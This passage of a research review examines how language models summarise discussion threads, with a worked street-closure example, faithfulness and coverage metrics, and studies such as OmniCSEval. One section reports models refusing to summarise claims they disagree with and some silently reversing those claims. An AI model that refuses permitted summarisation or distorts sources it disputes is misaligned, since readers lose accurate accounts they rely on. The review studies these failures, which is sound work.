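For longer threads, or to save money, developers summarise in batches and merge the results. Suppose a program cuts the street thread into four batches of ten comments, in the order people posted them. If each batch contains one of the four comments on disabled access, each batch summary may omit it as a point only one person made, and the merged summary would then omit it too. If the nine people who posted twice about cleaner air each appear in two batches, adding the batch counts gives 18 people. The concession may also end up in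 a different batch from the objection. The merging prompt would then contain "several people feared for the shops" and "one person withdrew an objection about the shops", with no way to tell whether that person was one of the several.

Keeping usernames and comment numbers in the batch summaries would solve the problems with counting and with the concession. A program can bring scattered arguments together by grouping the comments before summarising them. mRedditSumm, a method Overbay and colleagues published in 2023, clusters the comments, summarises each cluster and then summarises the summaries. Clustering would put the four comments on disabled access together, but it may also separate replies from the comments they answer.

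A program can also summarise the reply tree from the bottom up. It starts at the ends of the branches and summarises each comment together with the replies below it, until it reaches the first post. Zhang, Verou and Karger applied recursive summarising to discussion forums in 2017, before today's language models, in a system called Wikum. If the objection about trade, the answer to it and the concession are all on one branch, the summary of that branch can show that one person feared for the shops and then changed their mind. But the other nine objections about trade may be scattered over several branches, so they reach the top in separate summaries and are as hard to count as they would be in batches. A comment eight replies down may also be rewritten eight times on the way up, and a qualification such as "only on market days" could disappear at any step.

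Some indirect evidence supports keeping branches whole. Liu and colleagues tried giving models only part of each thread. When a search program picked individual comments by their similarity to the question, models were often less accurate than with the full thread, especially on how positions were distributed. Picking connected branches worked better, but gained little over using the full thread. A reasonable default is therefore to use one prompt if the thread fits, and to split it between branches if it doesn't.

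### ThreadSumm: searching over drafts

*ThreadSumm* breaks a thread into small statements and searches for a good way to recombine them. The model first lists the people, places and things that the thread mentions. For each one, it writes the thread's claims as short statements that make sense on their own. It then puts the statements in a logical order and writes two draft paragraphs. The same model scores each draft for coherence and coverage, and the order that produced the best draft goes forward to the next round. There are three rounds, and each thread takes five to eight calls to the model. The developers call this a Tree of Thoughts search, in which the tree is made of drafts rather than replies. The method ignores reply links because its developers wanted it to work on sites that do not provide them.

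ThreadSumm was tested on 250 Reddit threads averaging eight posts, 117 threads from a question-and-answer site averaging ten, and one 26-post thread from a Bitcoin forum. None of these threads is very long. Two students rated the summaries from 1 to 5. ThreadSumm averaged 4.9 for coverage and 4.6 for coherence. Its closest rival, a method designed for news timelines, averaged 3.7 on both, a plain prompt 3.4 and 3.5, and mRedditSumm 3.0 and 3.1. The automatic scores mostly agreed. On QAGS, which uses generated questions to detect factual inconsistencies between a summary and its source, ThreadSumm with Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55.7 on the Reddit threads, ten points ahead of the best rival, and 57.8 on the question-and-answer threads, 15 points ahead.

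Part of this lead comes from length. In the developers' own comparison, ThreadSumm's summaries averaged 169 words, while the other methods' averages ranged from 103 to 117. The students had to judge how well each summary covered all the points, which favours longer summaries. When the developers limited every method to five sentences, ThreadSumm's lead on QAGS shrank from 7.8 points to 5.8. With the same limit, ThreadSumm fell from first place to fourth out of five on SummaC, another automatic test of whether the source supports the summary.

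The printed example also raises doubts about what the search rewards. A Reddit user has found a 1988 Mazda 323 for sale and asks how much others would pay for it. The plain prompt's summary says that people suggested between $2,000 and $3,500. ThreadSumm's summary opens by saying that Japan produced many epic cars in the late 80s, then covers the mileage, the old lady who drove the car once a week and the timing belt, but never mentions that anybody asked a question. The developers present it as better because it contains more details, but it is clearly worse for someone who wants to know what was being discussed. It also states opinions as facts, without attributing them to anyone. In the street thread, this method could easily report both that shops would lose trade and that they would not, without showing that one person had moved from the first view to the second.

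### ArgCMV: key points from real exchanges

Most tests of key point analysis use ArgKP21, a dataset of one-sentence arguments. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) introduces a harder dataset, built from ChangeMyView discussions held in 2020. It contains 12,262 comments (called "arguments" in the dataset) on 3,131 topics. The comments average 197 tokens and 2.8 key points each, compared with 20 tokens and 0.8 key points in ArgKP21. People on ChangeMyView also tell stories about themselves and ask rhetorical questions, which contributors to ArgKP21 almost never do.

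GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference key points from all the comments on one side of a thread. GPT-4o then took one comment at a time and picked the key points that the comment expressed. Gurjar and colleagues processed comments singly to reduce invented matches, but when a comment used "this" to refer to an earlier one, GPT-4o could not look up what it meant. Two of the researchers checked samples of the matches. One judged 82% correct and the other 92%.

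They also used about 130 comments from 70 topics to check whether GPT-4o-mini had left any key points off its lists. One found a missing key point in 15.7% of cases and the other in 17.1%. The paper describes these percentages as shares of arguments, but they correspond to 11 and 12 out of 70, so a case is probably one side of a topic. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was only 0.33. If there were 70 cases, both found a gap in only about five of them, and at least one found a gap in about a quarter. Some of those gaps may depend on what each person counts as a separate key point. Even so, a system scored against these lists could lose marks for finding an argument that GPT-4o-mini missed.

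The older approach adapted badly to ArgCMV. Gurjar and colleagues retrained a 2024 system that links arguments in a graph and then divides the graph into groups. They scored how closely its key points matched the reference list in meaning, and the larger version got 61.7 on ArgKP21 and 48.7 on ArgCMV. Its key points were mostly reasonable, but it missed many on the reference list, probably because it was designed for arguments with one key point each. The real drop may be larger, since the researchers left out topics on which the system found no key points. Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters, scored 60.8 on ArgCMV without any training on the data. The comparison may favour language models, because one of them also wrote the reference lists.

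ArgCMV is closer to real debate than ArgKP21, but it still omits much of what makes threads difficult. Gurjar and colleagues kept only branches in which the first poster argues with one other person, so nobody joins in halfway or answers two people at once. The exchanges average 1.7 turns, with about four comments per topic, so a system could do well on this dataset and still fail on a thread of 500 comments.

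The dataset's stance labels are a more serious problem for anyone interested in concessions. Everything the first poster writes is labelled "pro", and everything the other person writes is labelled "con". But first posters sometimes change their minds, and they mark the reply that persuaded them with a delta symbol. Suppose someone starts a discussion there by arguing that closing the street would ruin the shops, and ends it with "You've convinced me, they'd be fine". Both comments would be labelled "pro", so a program that reproduced the labels perfectly would report that the poster still held the objection. The deltas could make a useful test, because they show where a person changed their mind and which reply persuaded them.

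### Does it matter where in the thread a comment appears?

Websites usually sort comments by time or by votes. If a model gives more weight to the start of its input, its summary will favour people who posted early or whose comments were already popular. If it gives more weight to the end, it may overemphasise the last quarrel. Concessions come after the objections they withdraw, so either bias can also affect whether the model still counts someone who has conceded, and so reports ten objectors instead of nine.

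Early language models could miss information in the middle of a long input. GPT-3.5's accuracy in answering questions could drop by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was there. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) still warns researchers that models can lose details from the middle of long prompts, and suggests condensing long texts first as a partial remedy. Condensing a thread would bring back the problems of batching.

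Newer models are much better at finding a fact wherever it appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer to five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model tested. Most models still did slightly better with the answer at the start or end. Position affected DeepSeek's models less when they reasoned at length before answering. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic, so threads in languages other than English may carry more risk.

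Finding one fact is easier than summarising, which requires the model to decide what deserves space. The evidence on summaries is mixed, and most of it comes from older or smaller models:

- *ARC* (2025) found that every model it tested covered arguments from the start and end of long legal cases better than those from the middle. The reference summaries of the same cases showed no fixed pattern.
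- *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found only a slight lean. Across models and datasets, the average similarity of summaries to the beginning of the source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860, and to the middle from 0.822 to 0.842.
- *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) recounts an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal, who sorted tweets by dialect before summarising them. The summaries could favour whichever group came first.

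*PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison for conversations, had ten small open models summarise 2,773 meetings, chats and customer calls. In short English conversations, 37–47% of each model's summaries leaned towards the start and 23–32% towards the end. In long ones, the lean almost disappeared. Sun and colleagues warn that this may not mean the summaries were better, since one that covers little of a long meeting can look balanced simply because it leaves things out throughout. Their measure is also rough. When they built summaries from only the first 15% of short conversations, it classed just 69% as leaning towards the start.

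*Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported bias comes from poor measurement. Many earlier studies traced summaries back to their sources by looking for shared pairs of words, which fails when the model rewords what it read. On one set of news summaries, half the source sentences this method picked were correct, compared with 78% of those picked by a program that compares meanings. Measured with the better method, models drew on later parts of news articles and chats more than human summarisers did.

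Rahimi and colleagues also joined pairs of texts in both orders to see whether position alone made a difference. The number of sentences a model used from a text changed by less than one on average, and some models favoured the first text while others favoured the second. They call these effects modest, but the effects are not always small for short chats. Llama 3.2 used 3.4 sentences from a chat when it came first and 2.6 when it came second, about a quarter fewer. If the same happened to two branches of a thread, the second would get less coverage simply because of its position.

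The closest evidence for public comments is reassuring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of comment order when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 comments, although these were separate contributions rather than replies. All the models in these tests are older than the leading models of late 2026, which are probably less affected by the position of text in the input, but a good score at finding facts would not prove that this holds for summaries.

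Anyone summarising a thread can check for this effect by changing the order of the comments and running the summary again. Moving whole branches is better than moving single comments because it keeps each reply under its parent. Summaries vary between runs even when the order stays the same, so the check needs several runs in each order. If disabled access appears in the summary whenever its branch comes first and is missing whenever the branch is in the middle, then whether the council reads about it depends on the branch's position.

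## How can one tell whether a summary says only what people said?

A faithful summary contains only what the discussion supports, even if the commenters were wrong. If a commenter claims that 40,000 cars a day use the street and the true figure is 4,000, a faithful summary attributes the claim to the commenter and keeps the figure of 40,000. Silently correcting it would be unfaithful, and so would adding a true fact about traffic that nobody mentioned.

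A faithful summary has to attribute arguments to the people who made them. "Shops would lose trade" is a forecast that ten people made, but without words such as "opponents argued" it reads as a fact. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of the 192 conversation summaries they examined. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake. It is worse in a dispute, because readers can mistake one side's prediction for something both sides accept.

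### Six ways to misreport a thread

Each unfaithful sentence below could appear in a summary of the street thread.

| Error | What the thread contains | Unfaithful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Nothing about times of day | "Commenters suggested closing the street only in the evenings." |
| Reversed stance | An ironic objection: "Lovely, nothing brings in customers like an empty street" | "One person expected the closure to bring in customers." |
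| Wrong attribution | One of the ten people worried about trade withdraws that objection | "One of the people worried about disabled drivers withdrew the objection." |
| Dropped qualification | One person fears for the shops, but only on market days | "One person feared that the shops would lose trade all week." |
| One person's view given as the group's | One parent blames exhaust fumes for a daughter's asthma | "Parents blamed exhaust fumes for their children's asthma." |
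| Reason attached to the wrong conclusion | Someone answers an objection by mentioning the car park behind the church | "Supporters wanted the street closed because there is a car park behind the church." |

The invented claim is the easiest to catch, since a search of the thread for "evening" finds nothing. Errors built from the thread's own words are harder to catch. A search for "church" finds the car park, but only someone who reads the exchange will see that nobody gave it as a reason for the closure. Researchers who study news summaries call this a discourse link error, a false connection of cause or time between two statements, and *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses it as one of its error types. For dropped qualifications, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts a summary as overgeneralising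 when it contains a broad conclusion and the original text has only limited ones.

Ramnath and colleagues had annotators look for such errors in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. The annotators found at least one invented or distorted statement in 70.3% of the summaries. They applied a strict standard, and the model is well behind current ones. But the model confused the speakers in some summaries even though each chat had only two, and a thread with 30 participants offers many more chances to do so. Inventions tended to come at the end, where the model added a closing comment of its own, so the last sentence is a good place to start checking.

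The mix of errors varies with the material. In summaries of whole books, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classed 95% of errors as unsupported additions and 5% as distortions of the source.

Some sentences are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. "One opponent changed their mind" is right if it refers to the shops and wrong if it refers to the closure, because the opponent conceded a point about the shops but never said they now supported closing the street. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) set such sentences aside in a collection of meeting summaries, and its annotators agreed more often about the rest. In a published summary, it is better to rewrite an ambiguous sentence.

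### When the model disagrees with a comment

Some errors happen because the model disagrees with the claim it is summarising. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (October 2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version made a claim that models accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. Each document presented its claim as the finding of a large research project. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries reported the claim faithfully for 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with, 32.3 percentage points less often than when it agreed. The gap was larger in bigger models. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 points with 70 billion.

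The models failed in different ways. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by refusing to write a summary, which it did 46.6% of the time. It reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3% of cases, while one training version of Tülu 3, an open model, did so in 46.9%. A silent reversal is more serious than a refusal because readers can't detect it without checking the source.

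The results on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions suggest a smaller risk for debates about opinion, since every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when given a plain request for a summary. Most of the street thread is of this kind. The risk is greater for comments that make a factual claim the model treats as false. If a commenter wrote that exhaust fumes have nothing to do with asthma, the model might omit or soften the comment, and the council would not learn that a resident believed this.

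*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), which tested how well models turn structured data into text, is more reassuring about large models. Small and medium-sized models invented about twice as much when the data were fictional or contradicted what they had learned in training. Large models were mostly stable, but there were still some failures. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and told to keep every value exactly, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. The two studies' results may differ because dates and names are seldom sensitive, and Zahraei and colleagues found that unfaithfulness rose more steeply with model size on sensitive claims than on plainly factual ones.

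### Checking one fact at a time

Early automatic checks counted the words that a summary shared with another text. This is a poor test of faithfulness, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Entailment models, which are trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, were an improvement. SummaC, one of the tests used on ThreadSumm, applies such a model sentence by sentence. Question-answering checks such as QAGS generate questions from the summary, answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers, so they miss any error that the questions don't cover.

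The standard method now is to have a language model split the summary into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own, and then compare each with the source. According to *CHI* (2026), a 2023 system called FActScore, which checked biographies against Wikipedia, established this approach. The score is a simple proportion:

faithfulness = number of supported facts ÷ number of facts in the summary

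The bad summary of the street thread, from the start of this report, splits into five facts.

| Atomic fact | Supported? | Evidence in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Most commenters want the street closed | No | 15 of the 30 people argued for it |
| Cleaner air is the main reason for closing it | Yes | Nine of those 15 gave this reason |
| A few people feared for local shops | No | Ten did, more than made any other argument |
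| The traders now accept the plan | No | One person withdrew one objection |
| Commenters called for more frequent buses | No | Nobody mentioned buses |

One of the five facts is supported, so faithfulness is 20%. A more lenient checker might accept "a few". If it also counted comments instead of people, it would accept "most commenters", because 24 of the 40 comments favour the closure. The same summary would then score 60%.

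The score also treats every fact as equally important. Adding five safe statements to the bad summary, such as that the street is in the town centre and that the council may close it, would raise its score from 20% to 60% without removing any errors. *CHI* objects that one number does not show what kind of mistake the model made. Three wrong names lower the score as much as three wrong figures, though a reader would deal with them differently. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore also publish the list of unsupported facts.

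### The largest test on conversations

The most extensive use of this method on conversations is OmniCSEval, a June 2026 benchmark that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They took 1,800 conversations, ranging from 128 to about 32,000 tokens, with 300 from each of six settings: daily life, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. They asked 28 models to summarise each conversation and gave no other instructions except the output format.

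DeepSeek-V3.2 split the resulting 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million atomic facts, roughly 22 per summary. Three other models voted on whether each fact came from the summary, and Zhou and colleagues discarded the 0.22% that failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checked the remaining facts against the conversations.

They also measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary contains. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation, then reviewed the lists and rejected 4,759 facts as not essential. Four of the researchers, working in pairs, examined the rejected facts and restored 1,659 on which both members of a pair agreed. No person reviewed the facts that Gemini 3 Pro kept, which make up about 94% of the 27,631 in the final lists. Completeness in this test therefore depends heavily on which facts Gemini 3 Pro selected.

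The table shows some of the results. The last column is the chance that a summary of 25 facts contains no unsupported ones, if errors are independent.

| Model | Completeness | Faithfulness, per fact | All 25 facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 96.4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 96.3% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 96.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B, without explicit reasoning | 59.8% | 95.3% | 30% |
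| Qwen3-235B, with explicit reasoning | 68.9% | 93.9% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 54.1% | 91.0% | 9% |

GPT-5 had the highest scores for both completeness and faithfulness. Its summaries were far more complete than those of GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, but the difference in faithfulness was not statistically significant. Explicit reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in writing before it answers, made Qwen3-235B's summaries more complete but less faithful. Other models' summaries were also generally more complete with reasoning, while their faithfulness did not improve or fell slightly. Someone choosing a model for a public consultation may have to decide whether missing points or unfaithful claims are worse.

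None of the six settings is an online forum. The closest are customer service exchanges on Twitter, which have two speakers, and city council meetings, which have more speakers but no branching replies. Informality seems to matter more than length. GPT-5 scored 98.2% on meetings, which average more than 10,000 tokens, and 93.1% on everyday chats of about 200 tokens. Comment threads can be long like the meetings and casual like the chats, so it is hard to say which score better predicts performance on them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the October 2026 study by Zahraei and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so neither set of results covers the leading models of late 2026.

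The absolute scores are less certain than the ranking. On facts that people had labelled, the checker, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy of 0.871, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported facts. It gave the human-written summaries that came with the conversations a faithfulness score of 81.6%, lower than the score of any of the 28 models. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of these summaries are sparse and heavily compressed. Some of the human writers may have relied on context that the transcript lacks, or the checker may have marked reasonable inferences as unsupported.

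### What 96% per fact means for a whole summary

If each fact in a 25-fact summary has a 96.4% chance of being supported and errors are independent, the chance that all 25 are supported is 0.964^25, or about 40%. Most summaries of that length would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. By the same calculation, the 1.4-point drop in Qwen3-235B's score lowers its chance of producing a summary with no unsupported statements from 30% to 21%. For nine summaries in ten to have none, the score per fact would have to be about 99.6%.

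Errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads the concession may get several facts about the shops wrong at once, which would concentrate the errors in fewer summaries. If errors always came in threes, about 74% of 25-fact summaries would be free of errors at the same score per fact. The true figure for GPT-5 could well lie between 40% and 74%.

Error rates can look very different when a test counts flawed answers instead of flawed facts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a leaderboard, run by the software company Vectara, for summaries and other answers based on supplied documents. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 15.9% for GPT-4o and 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's per-fact score in OmniCSEval would imply errors in about 61% of 25-fact summaries. These results do not contradict each other, because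 the texts, tasks and checkers all differ, but readers need to know what a rate counts to interpret it.

People who judge a summary as a whole tend to overlook single errors. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. They had five language models judge each sentence separately and found that the human labels often followed the average sentence score more closely than the worst one. They then checked 78 of the sentences that all five models had judged unfaithful in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A council officer who skims a summary and finds it "broadly right" is likely to make the same mistake. Checking each sentence takes longer but makes a good overall impression less likely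 to hide the error about the traders.

### True statements, wrong reasoning

A summary can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the argument. Suppose the reply about the car park persuaded the tenth person to withdraw the objection about trade. One summary reads "A commenter pointed out the car park behind the church. An opponent then dropped the objection about trade." Another reads "An opponent dropped the objection about trade. A commenter then pointed out the car park behind the church." A checker that splits these into separate facts and ignores "then" will give both full marks, even though only the first shows that a reply changed somebody's mind.

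Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o-mini break each summary into events and retell them in a different order, so that each event was still true but the story implied different causes. An evaluator then scored the correct and altered versions. Guessing would give about 50 on their scale, where 100 means the evaluator always rates the correct version higher. FActScore, which checks atomic facts, got 50.5. The best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once, got 64.2. The test used small or old models, and stories rather than debates, but FActScore failed because it checks facts one at a time, which it would still do with a better model.

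A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, notes that the remaining facts can mislead if caveats, conditions or counterevidence are lost. A summary that gave only the two arguments for closing the street would be faithful but suggest that nobody objected. To measure omissions, one has to start from the thread instead of the summary. *ARC* does this for legal cases by having GPT-4o label each argument in the source as supported by the summary, missing from it or misrepresented in it. The third label could catch a reversed stance, which a simple test for missing arguments would count as an omission.

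### Comparing the structure of the debate

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, check whether a summary preserves who supports or opposes what, and why. They represent a debate in the European Parliament as an argumentation framework, a network of statements joined by links that mean "supports" or "attacks". Some of the statements are the provisions under debate, such as a call to widen the remit of an EU agency. The others are arguments from speeches, which can support or attack a provision or another argument. Cunningham and colleagues build a second network from the summary and compare the two using five measures:

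- **Argument relevance** is the share of speech arguments that connect to at least one provision, directly or through other arguments.
- **Pro-con ratio** is the number of arguments for a provision divided by the number for or against it. An attack on an objection counts as an argument for the provision.
- **D-preferability-consistency** is the share of provisions that are acceptable in both networks or in neither. A provision is acceptable if it belongs to a set of statements that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack on the set.
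- **Balance-consistency** is the share of provisions that have net support in both networks, net opposition in both, or an exact balance in both.
- **ε-accuracy** is the share of provisions whose strength in the summary is within a chosen margin, ε, of their strength in the debate. Cunningham and colleagues use a margin of 0.1.

Balance-consistency and ε-accuracy both depend on a provision's strength, a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line between net opposition and net support. Each provision starts at 0.5 and each speech argument at 0.2. Two supporters with strengths a and b have a combined force of a + b − ab, and further supporters are added in the same way. Attackers combine by the same rule. The strength of a provision is then:

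strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

The street thread has one proposal, to close the street, with two key points for it and two against. Leaving replies aside, combined support is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. Combined attack is the same, so the proposal has a balanced strength of 0.5. If a summary omits disabled access, only one point against the proposal remains, with a force of 0.2, and the strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.58. This is within 0.1 of the original, so ε-accuracy is 1, but balance-consistency is 0 because the summary shows net support when the debate was even. If the summary also omits lost trade, the strength rises to 0.68 and both measures are 0, even if every sentence in the summary is faithful.

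Cunningham and colleagues applied the measures to summaries that Claude Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, wrote of two debates. The pro-con ratios are averages over all provisions.

| Measure | Debate 1: transcript | Sonnet | Haiku | Debate 2: transcript | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pro-con ratio | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
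| D-preferability-consistency | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance-consistency | – | 0.26 | 0.19 | – | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy | – | 0.52 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores for d-preferability-consistency mean little, because no provision was acceptable in either the debates or the summaries. The balance scores are much more worrying. For the first debate, even Sonnet's summary put only about a quarter of the provisions on the same side of the line as the original. For the second, no provision in Haiku's summary had a strength within 0.1 of the original. A conventional entailment check would have missed some of these errors, since it scored Haiku's summary of the first debate higher than Sonnet's (0.69 to 0.60), although Sonnet's did better on balance and strength.

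One provision in the second debate called for the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme and report on progress. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary had five sentences that counted as support and six as attacks. Haiku's had three and one, which made a contested provision look as if almost everybody favoured it.

However, the strengths may exaggerate the distortion. The combined force of arguments levels off as they accumulate, so a long debate tends to look more balanced than a short summary of it. With 20 direct arguments for a provision and ten against, the strength is 0.55, but with four for and two against, the same proportion, it is 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues also allowed sentences in a summary to support each other in both directions, while a speech could only support or attack what came before it. For the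 Better Regulation provision, three supporters and one attacker at their starting values would give a strength of 0.64, so the rest of Haiku's 0.89 must come from links between sentences. The pro-con ratio does not level off. It suggests that Haiku's summary of the second debate did favour the provisions, at 0.65 compared with 0.50, and that Sonnet's was close to the original on average.

The links are also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled them, and in a test it matched human labels for 68% of pairs. The human annotators agreed with one another on 76.6%, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Some links are loose. For example, the sentences counted as support for the Better Regulation programme included one about isolation not being an option and the EU needing to help companies of all sizes. The study covered two debates and did not test what readers understood, so it demonstrates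 a method more than it evaluates the models.

The method also cannot replace fact checking. The comparisons between debate and summary cover only the provisions, so a summary could replace every real argument with an invented one on the same side and still get a perfect score. Cunningham and colleagues leave matching individual arguments to future work. In a thread as short as the one about the street, a person can do this by hand by finding the comment behind each reason in the summary and confirming who gave it, for which side and in reply to what.

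## How can one tell whether an argument was left out or miscounted?

To find the arguments a summary omits, someone has to compare it with a reference list of the arguments people made. For the street thread, this list contains cleaner air, lost trade, children's safety and disabled access. Suppose a program returns four key points: "The air would be cleaner", "Shops would lose trade", "Children would be safer" and "There would be less pollution". The number of points is right, but cleaner air appears twice and disabled access is missing.

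### Scoring a list of key points

*Do You Hear The People Sing?*, the 2023 paper behind the clustering system USKPM, introduced two measures called soft precision and soft recall. Both need a function f(a, b), which scores how close two key points are in meaning. *Exploring Key Point Analysis with Pairwise Generation and Graph Partitioning* uses BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text. If A is the program's list, with n key points, and B is the reference list, with m, then:

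soft precision = (sum, over every a in A, of the highest f(a, b) for any b in B) ÷ n

soft recall = (sum, over every b in B, of the highest f(a, b) for any a in A) ÷ m

Soft precision is high when everything on the program's list resembles something on the reference list, and soft recall is high when the reverse is true. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, soft F1.

*Enhancing Argument Summarization* replaces degrees of similarity with a yes or no. A matching model compares every pair, and two key points match if their score is above a threshold:

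coverage score = (number of key points in B that match at least one in A) ÷ m

Altemeyer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the covered reference points instead, and also count the distinct arguments on the program's list. They averaged ten runs of each count. The second count gives redundancy:

redundancy = 1 − (number of distinct arguments in A ÷ n)

We can apply these to the street thread by assuming that identical key points have a similarity of 1, "less pollution" scores 0.8 against "cleaner air", and "disabled access" scores at most 0.4 against anything on the program's list.

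| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft precision | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) ÷ 4 | 0.95 |
| Soft recall | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) ÷ 4 | 0.85 |
| Coverage score, threshold 0.5 | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Redundancy | 1 − 3 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |
| Share of comments matched to a key point | 34 ÷ 40 | 85% |

The soft scores make the list look better than it is. Their harmonic mean is 0.90 even though a quarter of the arguments are missing, because the missing argument about disabled access still gets 0.4 for slightly resembling the one about lost trade. The duplicate hardly lowers soft precision, and a list that repeated "The air would be cleaner" four times would have a soft precision of 1. Altemeyer and colleagues point out that soft precision measures neither coverage nor redundancy, and they found that it hardly correlates with human ratings of coverage.

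The coverage score gives the right result here only if the threshold is sensible. At 0.35, disabled access would wrongly count as covered. Altemeyer and colleagues note that *Enhancing Argument Summarization* does not recommend a threshold.

The last row of the table is what Bar-Haim and colleagues call coverage. Anyone can compute it for a new thread because it needs no reference list, but it is a poor test for omissions. Adding the missing argument about disabled access to the program's list would raise it only from 85% to 95%, while the separate coverage score would rise from 0.75 to 1. A program can also raise it by matching comments more loosely, but this produces more wrong matches.

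Whether a rare argument should count as much as a common one depends on what the summary is for. *Enhancing Argument Summarization* gives the example of compulsory child vaccination, where the most popular of nine reference key points has 50 supporting arguments and the least popular has four. The coverage score weights all nine equally, on the grounds that a summary should show the range of reasons. This suits the council, which needs to learn about disabled access however few people raised it. It would suit a newspaper less if it wanted two sentences on what most readers thought.

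The same paper attributes some omissions to the design of the older systems. BarH, a 2020 program that picks key points from short, well-written comments, often had only a few candidates left from about 200 arguments, and with 100 or fewer it produced no list. On a thread of 40 comments, every argument might be missing for that reason.

*Enhancing Argument Summarization* tests whether a measure detects omissions by using artificial summaries of 25 arguments each, which cover all, three quarters or half of a topic's key points. ROUGE, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases, could not distinguish good lists from bad ones.

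If the program may return only as many key points as the reference list has, each duplicate takes the place of another argument, as "less pollution" did here, and so reduces the coverage the program can reach. Without a limit, a program can reach full coverage by listing everything several times, so a coverage score means little without the list's length or redundancy.

### Counting comments and counting people

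A list can contain all four arguments, with no duplicates, and still have the wrong numbers beside them. Coverage and redundancy don't measure this error, so prevalence needs its own check, which depends on what the numbers are supposed to count.

| Argument | Share of the 40 comments | Share of the 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| The air would be cleaner | 45% | 30% |
| Shops would lose trade | 25% | 33% |
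| Children would be safer | 15% | 20% |
| Disabled drivers would lose access | 10% | 13% |

Counting comments puts cleaner air 20 percentage points ahead of lost trade, but counting people puts lost trade three points ahead. A count of comments shows what the discussion was mostly about, which is useful to a moderator or someone studying how debates develop. A count of people better shows how widely participants share a view, and most readers will assume they are seeing this count.

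To count people, a program must match comments by the same author, but it does not need to identify that author. Liu and colleagues replaced usernames with pseudonyms that stay the same throughout a thread, which protects privacy while still letting a program recognise repeat posters. Counting accounts only approximates counting people, since one person can have two accounts and organised campaigns can post thousands of near-identical comments from many accounts.

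Some people post in several parts of a thread, so adding up the number of people in each part would count them more than once. A program should instead keep the list of names from each part and merge the lists.

### How errors get into the counts

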